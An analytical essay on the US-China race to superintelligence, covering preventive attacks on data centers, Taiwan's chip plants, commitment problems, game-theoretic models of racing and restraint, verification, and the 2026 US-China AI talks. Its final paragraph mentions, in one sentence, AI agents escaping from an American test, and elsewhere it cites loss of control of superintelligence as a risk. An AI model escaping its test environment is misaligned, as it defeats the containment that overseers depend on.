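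This protection weakens as people come to agree with Aschenbrenner. In RAND exercises, participants had to advise the US government on its response to the arrival of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that those who thought AGI would give the first country to have it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. There is little reason to expect officials in Beijing to think differently.

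### Who is more likely to attack

The most systematic study of the question comes from Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examine three scenarios and use four variables:

1. what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
2. how well the available ways of attacking would work
3. what those attacks would cost
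4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including the prospect that it will make extreme demands once it is stronger.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes, as its earlier version did, that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But the risk varies greatly with what leaders believe. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the paper's finding that the odds are highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable advantage for whoever is first. Aschenbrenner's series expresses these beliefs in almost the same words and tries to persuade governments of them, so he can't take much comfort from the low overall risk. Clark sees the same problem for anyone who warns officials about powerful AI.

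Burdette and Demelash also found that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. They don't expect this of China in particular, but if the United States gets to AGI first, as Aschenbrenner hopes, it would have the monopoly to protect. It would know what it had built, while China would still be guessing, and it might have new weapons that made a strike less dangerous. "The Manhattan Trap" concentrates on an attack by China and says much less about one by the United States.

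*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that officials rehearse when and how Washington might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote it, said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify military strikes on Chinese data centers, according to a *South China Morning Post* report quoted in *Quick Luddite Notes*. Stokes was talking about preparing for extreme cases, and the proposal is not government policy. But Chinese officials can read it, and it gives them a reason to expect American strikes.

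Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance, roughly, that China would come to expect near-total loss of power from an American superintelligence. If it did, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would set American AI back by at least six months through sabotage or attack. Together these make about 42 percent. That looks much more alarming than RAND's estimates, but it is compatible with RAND's view that war is improbable, because Delaney counts everything from hacking and hired saboteurs to nuclear weapons and considers the milder methods much likelier. Covert sabotage is more likely than war, but each side could mistake it for the start of something larger.

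Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed turning this danger into a source of stability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", no country would try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centers. They want governments to agree on the steps of escalation and to build data centers far from cities. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticized the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (RAND, 2025). Mazarr, restating their objections, says that each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia and be ready to start a war on ambiguous evidence. He adds that the nuclear peace of the Cold War rested on the opposite arrangement, in which neither side could gain by striking first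 because the other could always strike back.

RAND's researchers would rather make an attack pointless. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centers so that AGI does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy centered on resilience rather than on winning or slowing the race. This does more to protect against a Chinese attack than to ease China's fear. If China believes that a superintelligent America could disarm it, it will be more afraid if it can't destroy American data centers.

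### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims the island as its own. Aschenbrenner compared this to most of the world's uranium lying under Berlin in 1960. He also noted an "eerie convergence" between his own forecast of AGI in about 2027 and predictions from people who study Taiwan that China would be ready to invade by 2027. He thought there was a real chance that the last stage of the race would happen during a world war.

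The two dates are unrelated. The Taiwan date comes from American intelligence that Xi Jinping told his armed forces to be capable of an invasion by 2027, the hundredth anniversary of their founding. In December 2025 the Pentagon said in its annual report on the Chinese military that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. But in their March 2026 threat assessment, the US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. Aschenbrenner wrote only that China would be "ready", which still fits the official view and doesn't imply that China has decided to invade. The AI date has also moved, since he now expects superintelligence in 2028. Taiwan could still become more dangerous as AI advances, in three different ways.

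**Seizing the chip plants** is the weakest reason for an invasion. China is short of chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the ones it most lacks. But an army cannot capture a working chip industry. TSMC's plants need constant supplies and repairs from abroad, including from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. That support would stop on the first day of a war. The engineers might flee, and the fighting or the owners might wreck the equipment. Even if China got the plants running again, it would take years, and Aschenbrenner expects a lead of months to decide the race.

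China could deny chips to the United States without conquering Taiwan, by blockading the island or attacking its chip plants with missiles. Katzke and Futerman name chip plants among the likely targets of a preventive attack. Losing the plants would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, because Nvidia depends on TSMC, while Huawei has had to learn to do without it. Bombing a plant in Taiwan would also carry less risk of nuclear retaliation than bombing a data center in the United States.

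Cutting off Taiwan's chips would slow the United States over a year or more, but it would do almost nothing to stop an intelligence explosion already under way, because the chips in American data centers would keep running. China would therefore have to attack early, when it had the least evidence that it needed to. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and each new plant there reduces what China could gain from an attack. An attack would also do enormous economic damage to China, because its factories rely on Taiwanese chips and foreign customers. Attacking for this reason makes strategic sense only for a government already convinced that superintelligence will decide its fate, and China's government has shown few signs of that.

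A crisis between China and the United States over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a move toward formal independence or a collision at sea. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to become a war. Neither side could reliably measure the other's AI, so both might expect to win. Automated weapons would leave less time to think, and fear of a disarming first strike could make commanders quick to fire, even if Fearon is right that no such strike would work.

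The race could also affect when China attacks. If Beijing intends to take Taiwan some day and expects American superintelligence to make that impossible, it has a reason to attack sooner, whether or not it cares about the chips. It has a reason to wait if it expects AI to strengthen its own forces. Aschenbrenner's strategy aims to convince China that the United States will win, which strengthens the reason to attack sooner.

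A war that began over Taiwan could then spread to the AI industry. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force it to give in. Delaney thinks strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had started. Data centers have already been attacked in an ordinary war, when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. This third route is the most plausible of the three because it doesn't require anyone in Beijing to believe in superintelligence.

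Dependence on Taiwan's chips may restrain Beijing for now. People in Taiwan speak of a "silicon shield", meaning that China will not attack an island whose factories it needs and that the United States will defend the island for the same reason. American export controls weaken China's reason for restraint, because it has less to lose from the destruction of plants that are not allowed to sell it their best chips. Moving production to Arizona also gives the United States less reason to defend Taiwan.

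The controls may also persuade Beijing that Washington wants to keep China down. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about AI misuse became, after 2021 and 2022, a policy of stopping China from reaching AGI first. A Chinese leader who believed in superintelligence could see that policy as preparation for domination. But the controls also leave China with less computing power, and probably a weaker position in any war that depends on AI.

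Beijing's behavior so far does not suggest that the export controls are driving it toward war. Beijing has discouraged imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which it would hardly have done if it were desperate for foreign chips. It seems to prefer building its own chip industry, even if that means falling further behind for a while. That makes an attack over chips unlikely today, but it also means that China will depend on Taiwan's factories a little less each year.

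## Whether a deal or a treaty could prevent the war

Aschenbrenner proposes a deal with China to reduce the danger of a Chinese attack. Once it is clear that the United States will win the race, he writes, Washington should promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation, which presumably means not building a superintelligence itself. He expects China to agree because it will know that it can't win. He wants the offer to prevent a last-ditch attempt to sabotage the American project.

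His model is nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs. But the resulting 1968 treaty let the Soviet Union and China keep the bombs they already had. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer parallel. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later.

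### Why China might not believe the promise

War harms both sides, so two governments should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon gave several reasons why they sometimes fail. One is the commitment problem, in which the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep its promises later. The other side may then fight while it still can, even if today's terms are generous.

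An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to Aschenbrenner's deal. Suppose China's independence is worth 1 to its leaders this year and 9 in all later years together. An attack now has a 40 percent chance of preserving all of it and otherwise preserves none, so attacking is worth 4 minus the losses from fighting. If China waits, the United States will be able to take the later 9, so waiting is worth at most 1, even if Washington concedes everything this year. China therefore attacks if it expects to lose less than 3 from fighting.

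Now suppose that China would lose 0.5 from the strike itself and 20 from a nuclear war. If the risk of nuclear war is 10 percent, the expected loss is 2.5 and the attack is worth making, but at 20 percent the expected loss rises to 4.5 and the attack is no longer worth making. A promise of 30 percent of the later stake, if China believes it, adds 2.7 to the value of waiting, so China would have no reason to attack at either level of risk.

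| | 10% risk of nuclear war | 20% risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Value of attacking | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Value of waiting, no promise | 1 | 1 |
| Value of waiting, believed promise | 3.7 | 3.7 |

At a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, China does better to wait if its leaders see at least a 19 percent chance that Washington will keep its promise. Covert sabotage is harder to prevent. If it reduced China's payoff by the same 0.5 and had the same chance of success, but carried no risk of nuclear war, it would be worth 3.5, and China would hold back only if it were about 93 percent sure of the promise. An offer that China only partly believes might therefore prevent a war but not the milder attacks that Delaney considers more likely.

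The promise would have to remain believable once the American lead is decisive. The best guarantee would be a Chinese nuclear force that could still destroy American cities, since China could then retaliate if the United States broke its word. But if China keeps such a force, the lead is not decisive in Aschenbrenner's sense. And if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AI, China has less need of a promise.

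Washington could give China some of the benefits in advance. New medicines and cheap energy would be welcome, but they would not protect China from an American government that changed its mind. A copy of the superintelligence might, but handing one over would give up the lead that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have.

A better argument for the deal is that the United States might give up very little by keeping it. If superintelligence makes the economy many times larger, Americans could leave China its territory, its government and a large share of the new wealth and hardly notice the difference. The United States also had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. But China would have to trust every later president to see it the same way. Aschenbrenner describes the Chinese Communist Party as a regime that put a million Uyghurs in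 camps and wants a world order centered on China, and a president who agreed might not feel bound to leave the regime alone.

Beijing can also look at what happened to governments that relied on such assurances. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in 1994 after Russia promised to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

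A formal treaty would do little to change this. Katzke and Futerman, who favor cooperation, concede that no realistic commitment between states can outweigh the stakes when a state's survival depends on the outcome. Inspectors would not help either, because even if they showed that Washington was breaking its promise, China might be unable to do anything about it.

The offer would be more credible if Washington made it earlier, while China could still do serious damage. But an early deal would last only if it kept either side from gaining the power to break it. It would therefore have to limit the race itself, and Aschenbrenner thinks that kind of treaty cannot work.

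### Breakout

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international treaty on safety "fanciful". His main reason is the risk of breakout, in which a government secretly or suddenly leaves an arms agreement to gain a decisive lead. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a government that secretly starts a crash program could win before the others respond. Each government would be tempted to do this and would know that the others were too.

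Aschenbrenner contrasts an AI treaty with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts, but each kept thousands of warheads. If one had cheated and built a few hundred more, the other could still have destroyed it, and a small country building its first bombs could not have overpowered either. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because the first country to rebuild a few could threaten everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would be unstable in the same way, and that fast technological change would make it worse. He cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War as a case in which disarmament made a changing situation less stable.

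He also argues against the hope that governments will cooperate once they take AI seriously. A government that believes in superintelligence enough to fear losing control of it will also believe that if it comes second, it might never catch up. Better information about AI may therefore make both governments more frightened of the technology and more determined to get it first.

A treaty can survive cheating if the other side can detect it and catch up before the cheater's lead becomes decisive. Building a giant data center may take a year or more and would be visible to satellites, but a cheater that already has one may need only weeks for a forbidden training run. A treaty that limits how many advanced chips each side has would therefore be safer than one that only bans certain uses of them.

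### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing does not follow from Aschenbrenner's premises. They call the situation a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. The table in their paper has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, but their explanation of the game makes sense only with the values given here.

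| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Restraint is then worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better if p is more than 1/9. A government would need to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification can be "far from perfect" and still support a treaty.

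Nearly all of this optimism comes from setting the payoff for racing alone at 2. If that payoff is 9, restraint is best only if the chance that the other side will hold back is greater than 1/2. If it is 12, racing is best whatever the other side does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races even though both would be better off if neither did. Aschenbrenner doesn't use game theory, but his argument about breakout implies a high payoff for racing alone, because the country that breaks out wins the contest and no longer has a competitor pressing it to hurry.

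Katzke and Futerman put the number low because they think a country that raced alone would probably not benefit. Its rival might attack before the project was finished. It might lose control of the system, and if it kept control, whoever commanded the system might overthrow its government. They add that an advantage big enough to defeat a great power would probably require very fast progress in AI, which is when control is hardest.

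One of their own examples suggests that much more trust may be necessary. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares about its own survival will go ahead. On these figures, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one. The example leaves out the war that an American project might provoke and the danger to American democracy. If those raised the total risk of racing to 40 percent, 60 percent confidence would be enough, which is still far more than 11 percent.

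The payoff for holding back alone also seems too high. Their table sets it at 0, only 1 less than the payoff for a race, although they assume that such a country could lose its independence. If it were −10, with the other numbers unchanged, a government would need to be about 58 percent confident that its rival would hold back too. Their case for restraint would still hold, but weak verification would no longer be enough.

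No experiment can settle the value of racing alone, which depends on how likely people are to keep control of a superintelligence and how a nuclear-armed rival would react. Cooperation also requires both governments to place a low value on racing alone. If Xi thinks it is a disaster and an American president thinks it is worth 12, the president will race and Xi will have to respond.

### Could each side check on the other?

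Verification would give each government more confidence that the other was holding back. It would also reduce the advantage gained by cheating, because once one government was caught, the other would soon start racing too.

A treaty is difficult because inspections reveal other secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control tends to fail when inspectors must see so much that they threaten the inspected country's security. The problem is worst for technology that looks the same in civilian and military use and that a country uses throughout its economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fits this description and do not expect a treaty on AI as a whole to succeed.

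They think a superintelligence project would be different because it would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can see, and no country's economy would yet depend on its product. Governments could keep the computers that train superintelligence away from those that run military AI, so inspectors would learn little about weapons. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could catch what satellites missed.

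This argument was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now. The companies closest to superintelligence use their data centers to serve customers, train commercial models and automate their own research, so there is no separate project that a government could simply forbid. The automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion without any new building. A data center looks the same from above whether it is answering customers' questions or improving the company's AI, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or learned to do it with much less computing power.

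Aschenbrenner's security measures would make a deal even harder to verify, because he wants data centers to be isolated and few people to know what goes on inside them. These data centers could still admit inspectors who measured only how much computing power each job used. But both governments would have to agree on the measuring equipment and trust it, and they would need to start well before either was close to superintelligence.

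### RAND's version of the game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a RAND model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI first, and it gets a payoff of A while the other gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c, which represents disasters such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or war.

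If both go at the normal pace, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Accelerating alone therefore adds (0.5 − x) to a country's chance of winning, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that keeps to the normal pace has a 20 percent chance of winning against one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then gains a country 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If the shared cost is below 2.4, both countries accelerate whatever each expects the other to do. If it is higher, joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, which gives the game the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

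The difference A − B corresponds to Aschenbrenner's decisive advantage, and c to his critics' fears. Convincing governments that AI is extremely powerful may raise both, so we can't tell from that alone which game they will be playing. The formula also implies that better security and export controls could either encourage or discourage racing. If they stop the loser from catching up later, they widen the gap between first and second place, which gives both countries more reason to accelerate.

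In the RAND model, unlike the trust dilemma, someone always builds AGI, so restraint means building it more slowly, whereas Katzke and Futerman want an agreement not to build superintelligence at all. The model also assumes that the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that sees its rival accelerating therefore loses nothing by doing the same, which probably makes racing look more attractive than it is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. They also note that the game would change if the second country could benefit from the first one's work, as Karl Mueller thinks China might.

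In another version, the countries choose again in each round whether to accelerate, until AGI arrives. They can then punish cheating by accelerating in later rounds, and restraint can be the better choice if it brings better returns in the meantime. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, because a later round becomes less likely. Suppose the one-time gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost. If the chance of AGI arriving in a given round rises from 10 percent to 50 percent, the advantage of restraint in the meantime has to be nine times as large to keep a country from accelerating. Aschenbrenner now expects superintelligence in 2028, so by his timetable the best time to negotiate is already passing.

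Other RAND modeling is gloomier. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons or a first-strike option worsens the outcome. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers to both countries that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

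In all these models, cooperation depends on what each government believes about the danger and the other side. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even governments with good reason to cooperate will need ways to share information and check on each other.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to another round by November and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. Some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

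The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but they are less about superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense than the name suggests. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The Chinese government uses "AI" in its statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments commit in their statements to "exchange views" on risks and benefits.

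Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to also exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

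Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

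The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Such a rule might reduce the danger of an accidental war in a crisis over Taiwan, but it would not slow the race, because a country could follow it and still build superintelligence.

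The incident channel could be more useful than its vague terms suggest. If AI agents escaped from an American test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese network, a quick warning might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. Shared testing methods could also help the two governments agree on how dangerous the technology is, which Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for cooperation. But neither measure would limit what the two countries build or let either inspect the other's data centers.
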